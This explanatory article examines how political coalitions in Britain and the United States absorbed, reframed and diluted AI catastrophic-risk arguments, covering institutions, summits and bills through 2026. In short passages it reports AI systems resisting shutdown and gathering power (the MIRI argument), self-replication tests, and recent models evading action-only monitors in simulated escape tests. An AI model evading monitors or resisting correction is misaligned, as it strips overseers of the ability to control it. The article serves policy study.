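# How policy coalitions take up AI safety arguments, and what they change

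## Safety arguments and the study of policy coalitions

The catastrophic-risk argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is the claim that advanced AI could cause mass death, lasting loss of human control or comparable harm, and that policy should prevent it. For about two decades, the argument was confined to a small circle of researchers and their funders. Since 2023, versions of it have entered government policy in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and China, mostly through security officials, AI companies, consumer and labour organisations, populist politicians and ruling parties, whose aims are older than their interest in AI. Most of these groups kept some parts of the argument, replaced others and dropped the rest.

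Political scientists have studied ideas passing from one group to another in this way in debates over whaling, the ozone layer and water rights, and they have several theories about it. Applying those theories to AI requires knowing roughly what the argument is and who first made it.

### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control is the danger that an AI system acts against human wishes and nobody can stop or correct it. The worry is older than the field of AI safety. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer. *Contesting AI Safety*, from Tech Policy Press, traces the present argument to that passage.

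The modern version of the argument starts from two claims that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, makes in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The first is that developers are on course to build systems smarter than people, and the second is that nobody knows how to make sure such systems have goals compatible with human survival. A system with other goals would have reason to gather resources and power, because these help with almost any goal, and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. If it were also more capable than the people resisting it, it would win. MIRI concludes that nobody should build a system that could cause extinction without "justified confidence in a positive outcome". On this argument, even a careful company with good intentions could cause the disaster.

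Misuse is the danger that people will use AI to do serious harm, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The system does what its user wants, and the harm comes from the user's intent. This makes misuse politically easier to act on than loss of control. Governments already have police forces, intelligence services and weapons controls for dealing with hostile people, and they can add AI to that work without accepting any contested theory about the goals of machines. To address loss of control, they would have to restrain companies, often their own country's most valuable ones, based on a forecast.

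Safety researchers usually present the two dangers together. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, list biological weapons and cyber warfare beside rogue AI systems among the field's main concerns. Some remedies also serve both, since a test for dangerous abilities is useful whether the danger comes from the model or from its user. An argument about one danger can therefore easily lead to a policy for the other. The field's outer boundary is also unsettled. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simple view that any research meant to prevent harm from AI counts as AI safety, and find that it fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk.

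### Who carried the argument into politics

The first people to campaign about loss of control over AI had little to do with government. Campos and Schiff trace this concern back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI under another name in 2000 and at first wanted to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people. The institute changed direction in 2005, after its staff concluded that such a system might wipe out humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford the same year, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to many more readers.

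The companies that now build the most advanced AI had early ties to this circle. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's lead donor, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and helped found OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who had led safety work at OpenAI, later left to start a competitor, Anthropic. Most of the field's money came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which had made $330 million in grants by 2023. That included $30 million to OpenAI, and people in the field still argue about whether the grant bought influence over safety or just helped the company speed up.

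The AI safety movement became involved in politics late. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew public attention to AI, and Campos and Schiff single out three events in 2023 that turned that attention into alarm. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most eminent researchers, resigned from Google, citing his fears about AI. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Funders then moved money towards policy, and part of the movement began campaigning publicly.

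It is hard to say who belongs to this movement. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, calls it a fluid group defined by a shared worry. Its members include computer scientists and law professors, and some are paid to build the systems they warn about. The group had no settled agenda when he wrote.

### Coalitions and their beliefs

Paul Sabatier, an American political scientist, set out the best-known theory of policy alliances in *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988) and developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. They meant it for disputes in which goals conflict, experts disagree about technical matters and several levels of government take part. The basic unit is the policy subsystem, which consists of the officials, groups and rules that deal with one policy area in one territory, such as water policy in California. Within a subsystem,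 people form advocacy coalitions, which Weible and Nohrstedt define in *The advocacy coalition framework* (2012) as groups whose members share certain beliefs about the policy problem and coordinate their actions to more than a trivial degree.

The beliefs come in three levels, which Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, describe as a hierarchy:

- Deep core beliefs are the most general: views about human nature, about liberty and equality, about government and markets. People form them largely in childhood and seldom change them.
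- Policy core beliefs apply to a whole subsystem. They concern how serious the problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts and who should have the authority to act.
- Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the rules of one programme or the seriousness of a problem in one place. People revise these most easily.

Sabatier and Weible give the example of land use around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada. One side wants to develop the land and the other wants to preserve it, and that division hardly changes. The two sides might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe.

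This hierarchy leads to one of the framework's hypotheses, that a coalition will give up secondary beliefs before it admits any weakness in its policy core. An established coalition may be able to accept the catastrophic-risk argument without changing its mind about anything it already cared about. A consumer organisation that blames powerful companies for most harm to the public can accept that AI might kill a great many people, provided that a powerful company is to blame. A security agency can accept it too, provided that the culprit is a hostile state. Absorption, in which a coalition takes up an outside argument as part of its own programme, should therefore change the argument more than the coalition.

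That expectation needs some caution, because Weible and Nohrstedt report that some coalitions have kept their members for years while others have lost people to the opposing side. The framework also calls for observation over a decade or more, and most AI policy on catastrophic risk is about three years old. A hypothesis that looks safer, also described by Weible and Nohrstedt, is that opposing coalitions learn from each other more readily where there are accepted data and an accepted theory. Neither exists for the chance of a future AI catastrophe, so new research is unlikely to settle the matter between coalitions the way a measurement of water quality sometimes can.

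### Do AI safety researchers form an epistemic community?

Another theory attributes influence to expert knowledge. Haas (1992), introducing a special issue of *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share normative beliefs that give them a reason to act, causal beliefs about what produces the problem and what policy would do about it, notions of validity (standards for judging knowledge in their field), and a common policy enterprise.

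Officials facing an unfamiliar technical problem are uncertain what their own country's interests are, so they turn to people who can explain causes and consequences. Experts who win that role can define what the state wants, and their influence lasts if they gain posts in ministries and international bodies. Atmospheric scientists had this role in the negotiations over the ozone layer. Haas noted that politicians also call in experts to justify what they already intended to do, and to have someone to blame if it goes wrong.

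Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues apply the term "epistemic community" to AI safety. They describe overlapping groups, drawn from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices) and the study of existential risk, which merged into one community. Frazier quotes them on the spread of its members through industry, academia and policy organisations. The community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues also consider funding important, especially the sums that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried promised in 2022. His exchange went bankrupt that year and his fund dissolved, but the community carried on. Their definition of an epistemic community is looser than Haas's. It requires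 shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, which cover his first and third criteria but not the other two.

The AI safety field fits the concept of a policy coalition well in its shared values. People in the field hold that human extinction would be an immense loss and that even a modest chance of it justifies spending a career on preventing it.

People who worried about an AI catastrophe did not all share the same causal beliefs. Campos and Schiff describe a split that dates from about 2015. MIRI and its allies thought that making AI safe was an extremely hard technical problem and that AI's abilities might leap ahead suddenly. Amodei, the researcher Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy thought the problem more tractable and expected gradual progress, which would leave time to learn. These opposing accounts of how the catastrophe would come about lead to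 opposing advice.

Disagreement is wider still among AI experts more broadly. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which has had many AI researchers as guests. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk and paired optimistic ones with pessimistic ones. In 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions could not both be true, compared with 37 per cent for conclusions about AI and employment. The speakers differed mainly in their forecasts and causal premises, and seldom over current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, who believes that nobody can control a superintelligent system permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from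 a failure. Podcast guests are not a random sample, and LeCun is a critic of the safety field, so the result is weak evidence about agreement within that field. It does show the range of advice a minister could get from AI experts.

Whether safety researchers share notions of validity depends on how strictly one reads Haas. He required standards that members define for themselves, which a community with its own forums, forecasting methods and prizes has. But he also required that society recognise the expertise, and here the field's separateness counts against it. Much of its research has appeared without formal peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a similar point, arguing that by working apart from academia, these researchers avoided its problems but perhaps gave up some of its strengths. Peer review could not fix a deeper difficulty, which is that nobody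 can observe a series of human extinctions and see which precautions worked, as Campos and Schiff point out. Environmental groups, by contrast, can count species or measure carbon dioxide. Even well-informed funders of AI safety therefore have little evidence to correct them.

The field has, at best, a partial common policy enterprise. Nearly everyone in it wants governments to take catastrophic risk seriously, but some of their advice is incompatible. Some want to halt advanced AI development until a technical solution is in sight, while others want to keep improving language models until the models can do safety research themselves.

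Haas also wrote that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would not. This test is hard to apply to AI safety because the predicted event lies in the future and can happen only once, so it is unclear what would count as an anomaly. Haas classes groups that share principles but dispute causes as interest groups and social movements, and AI safety seems closer to these than to the ozone scientists. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticizes most later research for applying the concept narrowly, to groups of scientists, so the mixed membership of AI safety should not disqualify it, though the disputed causes are a more serious objection.

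Governments have listened anyway, most famously at the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. But when experts give a government conflicting causal accounts, it can pick the one that suits its existing institutions, a choice the ozone negotiators mostly lacked.

### Security language and the choice of policy area

Two further theories concern where an issue ends up. The first is securitisation theory. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) argued that nothing is a security issue by nature. An issue is securitised when someone with standing presents it as an existential threat to something people value, and thereby wins support for "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind". They treated this as an act performed in words, like a promise, but it succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim and acts on it.

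The catastrophic-risk argument needs almost no adapting for this purpose, since it is already about survival. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), adds that abstract threats are easier to securitise than familiar ones, because the public has no direct experience to set against them. It also notes that only security institutions can classify information and decide who takes part in a programme. Buzan and his co-authors belonged to what scholars call the Copenhagen School, whose members disliked much of what they described. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they feared escalating responses outside legal and political limits, including the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions alarm another and leave both less safe. This is a problem for AI safety advocates, because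 the language that gets a government's attention may also produce secrecy and an arms race, which many of them count among the causes of catastrophe. The effects of such language may differ between countries, and *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) examines this by comparing three.

Security is only one of the policy areas to which a new issue can be attached. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff introduced the term subsystem shopping for attaching an issue to whichever existing policy area is most politically favorable. They distinguish it from the older idea of venue shopping, which means choosing the institution that will handle a particular proposal. Subsystem shopping determines what kind of issue it is in the first place. For example, treating an algorithm as a criminal justice issue rather than an education issue changes which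 existing lobbies and party disputes become attached to it.

A survey emailed to 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021 received replies from 129 offices in 44 states. Of those who responded, 65 per cent wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73 per cent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties differed more on specific policies. Two thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, and 51 per cent of Democrats saw more risk than benefit in police use of AI, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans.

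Jacobson and colleagues then followed four cases of enacted regulation. The most instructive is a 2019 Idaho bill on algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial, which began as a measure for both fairness and transparency. When opponents disputed that the tools were racially biased, the sponsor argued for transparency alone, the bill lost its requirement to show freedom from bias, and the legislature passed the narrower version unanimously. The director of the American Bail Coalition, a trade body for bail insurers, played a central role in drafting the bill. The coalition's members lose business when courts release people without bail, so an industry with a financial interest in the issue had taken up a civil liberties argument about algorithms.

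In 2019, Illinois legislators of both parties agreed that employers must tell applicants when AI reviews their video interviews and obtain their consent. Two years later, they began to divide over a proposal to make some employers report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, with insurers opposing it and civil rights and consumer groups supporting it. The next year, some Republicans who had fought that bill voted for one on facial recognition, which covered schools as well as the police and had the support of six academics. Researchers who studied these bills suspect that much of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats may have accepted weak rules as a first step and Republicans may have accepted them to prevent stronger ones.

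The study has limits, several of which Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge. About 2 per cent of legislators replied, and Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample against 54 per cent of all legislators. The cases include only bills that became law, so they cannot show how partisanship defeats a proposal. All of the evidence predates ChatGPT, and none of the four laws was about catastrophe. The study shows that advocates can move AI between policy areas and that the move changes who supports them, but it provides no evidence on whether the same holds for the risk of extinction.

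### Rival accounts of AI

Safety advocates also compete with people who think the advocates have misunderstood the problem. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three accounts of AI, using one text from each camp. MIRI represents those who fear extinction and want international controls, including an "off switch". A 2023 manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen represents accelerationists, who want faster development. He argues that technology can solve any material problem, that growth is the source of everything good, and that regulators are in the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who care about the harm AI does now, such as surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias. DAIR emphasises the freedom of marginalised communities to refuse a harmful system altogether.

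Andreessen's text can hardly represent everyone who wants faster progress, but the comparison still shows what is in dispute. Critical scholars object that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms, while accelerationists object that delay also harms people by withholding cures and wealth. Both objections are about what a government should do first. Neither shows that catastrophe is unlikely, and a coalition can hold both while believing in catastrophic risk.

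Coalitions can also combine the accounts. Critics of present harms and safety advocates both want independent audits, as Campos and Schiff observe, so they can support the same bill for different reasons. Safety arguments can also be combined with accelerationism. An official who believes AI is as powerful as safety advocates say may reasonably conclude that his own country must have it first, and so support the policy those advocates fear most.

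### Five questions for comparing cases

To see what a coalition has done to the argument, one needs to ask the same things of each version:

1. What is the threat?
2. Who is responsible for it?
3. What is the remedy?
4. How binding is the remedy?
5. Who decides, and do they decide in public or in secret?

This list is original to this reference, although most of it draws on the theorists' work. The questions about threat, responsibility and authority correspond to policy core beliefs, on which a coalition should be least willing to compromise. The questions about remedy and force follow Jacobson and colleagues, who found that legislators agreed on a problem but then disagreed about the tools for addressing it. The item on secrecy comes from the literature on securitisation.

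A coalition can change a safety argument by reframing it or by diluting it. The two are easy to confuse, and a single policy can do both. Reframing keeps the sense of alarm but changes the threat, who is blamed or the remedy, as when a warning about uncontrollable machines becomes a warning about a foreign army. Dilution keeps the stated aim but weakens the duties meant to achieve it, as when a requirement to prevent a disaster becomes a requirement to publish a plan.

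The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 is a useful first case because it is so short. Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta signed.

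The sentence names extinction as the threat but doesn't explain how it would happen, so a reader may imagine a rogue system or a terrorist with a chatbot. It doesn't assign responsibility, which was convenient for the three chief executives, who could sign without accepting blame, but also allowed their critics to sign beside them. It offers no remedy beyond "mitigating" the risk, so there is nothing to make binding. "Global" implies that governments should act together, but the sentence doesn't specify which body would decide or how openly. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, was more specific in the press release, which few people remember. He mentioned malicious use as an immediate risk, future AIs as a threat to human existence, and cooperation over nuclear war as a model.

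The statement was deliberately short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports a preamble in which the organisers said they wanted to "open up discussion" of risks that people found hard to voice. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, expressed the hope of bringing the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without embarrassment. A longer text that proposed a remedy would have lost signatures, because the experts disagreed deeply about remedies. The drawback was that anyone who later accepted the priority could supply the rest. The sentence's two comparisons already pointed to different policy areas, since pandemics fall to health ministries and nuclear war to defence departments and diplomats, who do much of their work in secret.

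## The United Kingdom: from AI safety to AI security

In 2023 the British government hired people from the AI safety field to tell it how dangerous the newest AI models were. The office they staffed still tests models, under a different name, but no British law requires companies to allow the tests.

### Safety researchers enter government

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April 2023, according to UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023). Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had argued in the *Financial Times* that same month for slowing the race to what he called "God-like AI". He reported to both Sunak and the technology secretary. When he arrived in June, the technology department employed one researcher with experience of frontier models (the most capable models of their time), who had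 paused his PhD to take the job. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported in its first progress report that its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience.

Some of the recruits had worked at the safety organisations Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human Compatible AI. Paul Christiano joined the advisory board. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, became a partner. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its second report that by October Apollo Research was also advising it on loss of human control. Within months, safety researchers had the kind of government posts that, according to Haas, make experts' influence last.

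The advisory board also included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, so intelligence officials and safety researchers were advising the same office well over a year before a minister put "security" in its name.

The Taskforce had no power to demand anything from a company. In June 2023 several large AI developers promised it early access to their models, and its testing plans depended on that promise.

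### Bletchley Park and its critics

In a speech on 26 October 2023, Sunak quoted that May's extinction statement and said that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and instead announced an AI Safety Institute to continue the Taskforce's work. The Taskforce said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

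A week later the government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and named both misuse and failures of control as possible causes. The declaration went further than the extinction statement by naming these causes and by giving developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The signatories proposed testing and more meetings, but nothing in the declaration was binding. Eleven countries and the leading companies agreed to work together on safety evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024).

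At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were also voluntary. The companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level.

Researchers and campaigners who worked on AI's existing harms thought the government was listening to the wrong people. In September 2023 Politico's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* linked several of the Taskforce's advisers and partners to effective altruism and reported fears that a narrow group had captured the debate. Just before the Bletchley summit, the Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups coordinated a letter signed by more than 100 organisations and individuals. The signatories called the summit a "missed opportunity" and complained that it had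 excluded the workers and communities AI was already affecting.

The government said it could do both jobs. The Independent quotes Sunak's promise that the institute would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". The promise had some basis, since the Taskforce had just recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating social harms, and had chosen societal harm as one of four subjects for its demonstrations at the summit. But the institute's first test results, published in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards against misuse, and autonomous systems, and did not cover bias. The critics had been roughly right about what the priorities were, though that doesn't show the priorities were wrong.

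### The change of name

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute. That December, *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) called Britain an exception among Western governments because its safety commitments had mostly survived a change of party.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out work by the institute on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department would cover those subjects. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on matters such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It was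 also to work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory to assess the scientific abilities of frontier models.

Loss of control remained a stated concern after the shift to AI security. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle listed it among the subjects the institute's scientists were studying and said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Few ministers anywhere had put it so strongly. But he placed it second, presenting hackers, fraudsters and weapons as the risks of today and the models themselves as a risk for "tomorrow".

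He also changed who would see the institute's test results. The institute would test models from any country and share the results with Britain's allies, but would not discuss them in public. He assured companies that testing was not "a barrier to market access". The same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services.

The critics from 2023 now had more to object to. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported their reaction. AI Now, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, objected that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, where the systems' vulnerabilities could endanger national security.

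The timing suggests that the new name was meant for Washington. Days earlier, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said that American AI must stay free of ideological bias. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Downing Street said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. It denied following the American lead. On the day of Kyle's announcement, Vance also spoke in Munich, where he attacked European governments, including Britain's, over free speech. Kyle's remarks about bias and speech are consistent with wanting to keep the institute on good terms with the new administration.

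That evidence is circumstantial, and Kyle (2025) gave a different explanation in a statement to Parliament, writing that the name "better reflects" priorities the team had "always focused on". The test results of May 2024 support him. Both accounts can be true, since an institute that had done little on bias could drop the subject with little change to its work.

### What the institute has published since

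Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". Meyer (2025), reporting the name change in *Fortune*, described the institute's original aims as preventing AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons and studying the possible loss of control over a superintelligent AI, with a partial focus on bias and misinformation. If the institute's work had changed with its name, research on loss of control should have shrunk.

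This work seems to have grown. In May 2026 the institute published *Loss of Oversight*, on how people might lose the ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems. In December it published a technical study based on its own tests of unreleased models, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and nobody can guarantee that they will behave as intended. Developers therefore often use a second AI model to monitor an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down while planning them, and to block the agent before it does damage. This method works only as long as the actions and written reasoning reveal when the agent is misbehaving.

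Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers monitoring more broadly and reports that models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones at getting past a monitor that saw only their actions. One of the real incidents the institute cites happened during its own testing. This is research on loss of control as safety researchers use the term.

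The AI Security Institute also still studies social effects. It features a large study of how conversational AI persuades people, published in *Science*, beside its work on hacking. The institute's work therefore changed less than its new name suggested. It stopped working on bias, started working on crime and continued its work on catastrophic risk. However, outsiders can judge only the published work, and Kyle had said that some results would stay private.

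The research also reached the prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes this view to his talks with the institute and with the heads of AI companies. He asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him.

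### The frontier AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said he would legislate within a year to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. Ministers then delayed the bill, and *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that they were doing so to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle wanted a larger bill that would also settle a dispute over AI and copyright, which meant waiting at least another year.

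ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, tried to hold them to the promise by briefing parliamentarians one at a time. It had briefed more than 70 by May 2025, and by that December more than 100 had publicly backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The statement they signed describes superintelligent AI as a threat to "national and global security", so the campaigners were also using the language that ministers preferred. That is a lot of support for a subject few politicians had discussed three years earlier, but it is still well under a tenth of the roughly 1,500 members of the two Houses, and ministers decide which government bills Parliament debates.

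Pressure grew in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents from American companies had attacked government systems in several countries. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and an oversight body with real powers, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs in a letter that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration (Narayan, 2026). Within weeks he said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the power and data centres to build one, and that its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. When Breese (2026) put this to John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Buyers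 said the minister was "overstating the position". Developers who train on unlicensed material in Britain risk lawsuits from the owners, but this does not amount to a ban.

The most detailed case for a law came from a Commons committee with a Labour chair and a Labour majority. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British protection. No statute gives the institute access to models, requires companies to report incidents or lets anyone halt a release, and there are too few controls on how companies use models internally before release. The committee wrote that the institute "is not a regulator" and that nothing guarantees anyone will act if its assessment of a model is less favourable than the company's.

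*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government also proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Jacobson and colleagues would call this use of a cyber security bill subsystem shopping. It is unclear how far ministers mean to take the proposal. When Burnham's office described the bill on 30 November, it mentioned hospitals, energy, water, data centres and IT providers, but no powers over AI developers.

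The government will not introduce a dedicated AI law for now. Ministers want an international agreement first and hope to secure one during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which independent experts could check how developers manage risk. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected even a legal duty to submit models for independent testing before release. He argued that companies might respond by withholding their best models from Britain, and that no country could pass such a law alone while the United States and China were competing (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). That same week, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for testing before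 release to become the norm. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

The British government has diluted the catastrophic-risk argument far more than it has reframed it. Burnham describes the threat much as safety researchers do, and he wants outsiders to check the companies, but the government has dropped the obligation for companies to accept those checks.

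The institute's success has become one of the arguments against a law. Leicht had advised safety advocates to build institutions before pressing for regulation, because institutions make fewer enemies and would have credibility when the next chance came. The institute earned that credibility, but according to Constantin, officials now fear that creating a regulator could end the institute's early access to American models, on which its work depends.

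### Washington asks to go first

That access had already failed once, even without a British law to provoke it. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK safety watchdog* (Koopman, 2026), published in City AM on 25 September 2026, reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from the British institute until US agencies had examined them. Those agencies now had their own testing programme. A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

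Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the AI Security Institute, saying that access was initially limited to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen it. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had acknowledged that month that his staff had not received Anthropic's latest model, but said they still had "strong relationships" with all the frontier developers and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

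The Trump administration dropped the request within three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) credits the news to a *Telegraph* report of 11 October. The next day, Narayan confirmed that the institute would keep its access and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to preserve it, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

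Reynolds could cite the episode as proof that access depends on goodwill, which a law might damage, and Byrne's committee could reply that it shows goodwill is not enough, but neither has a complete answer. A duty to submit models before selling them in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic was offering it only to Americans. If the two governments gave a company conflicting instructions, it would probably obey its own government. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

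## The United States: pre-release testing moves to the security agencies

The American agencies that asked to see new models ahead of the British institute had begun this work only a few months earlier. Under President Joe Biden, a safety institute in the Commerce Department was responsible for testing frontier models. Donald Trump's administration renamed the institute but let it continue testing. In June 2026, after an American company built a model that was extremely good at finding ways to break into other people's software, Trump gave the leading role to the Treasury and the security agencies. Both times, the government kept the tests but justified them by a different danger.

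### Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can impose duties on companies only where Congress has authorised this by law. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. A company training a sufficiently powerful model had to report this to the government, explain how it was protecting the model from theft, and hand over the results of its own safety tests. The order did not require the company to let officials test the model or to get permission before releasing it.

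The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that regulators like such thresholds because companies can measure computing power, know the figure before training starts, and need expensive hardware to reach it. But the figure is only a rough guide to danger, because a company can stay just under the threshold, better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing power, and cheap further training can give a finished model new skills.

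Biden's officials also gave three examples of serious risk in the federal order's definition of a covered model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful cyberattacks; and a model's use of deception to evade human control. The last is loss of control, which the order listed alongside two kinds of misuse.

The administration announced the US AI Safety Institute during the week of the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. Paul Christiano, who was already advising the British Taskforce, became its head of AI safety in 2024. Like its British counterpart, the institute had no power to make companies hand over their models. In 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release.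 According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier companies.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting duties ended with it. The institute survived, but in June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That left little room for a danger that is still mostly a forecast. Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name four months earlier, but the new American name included neither word.

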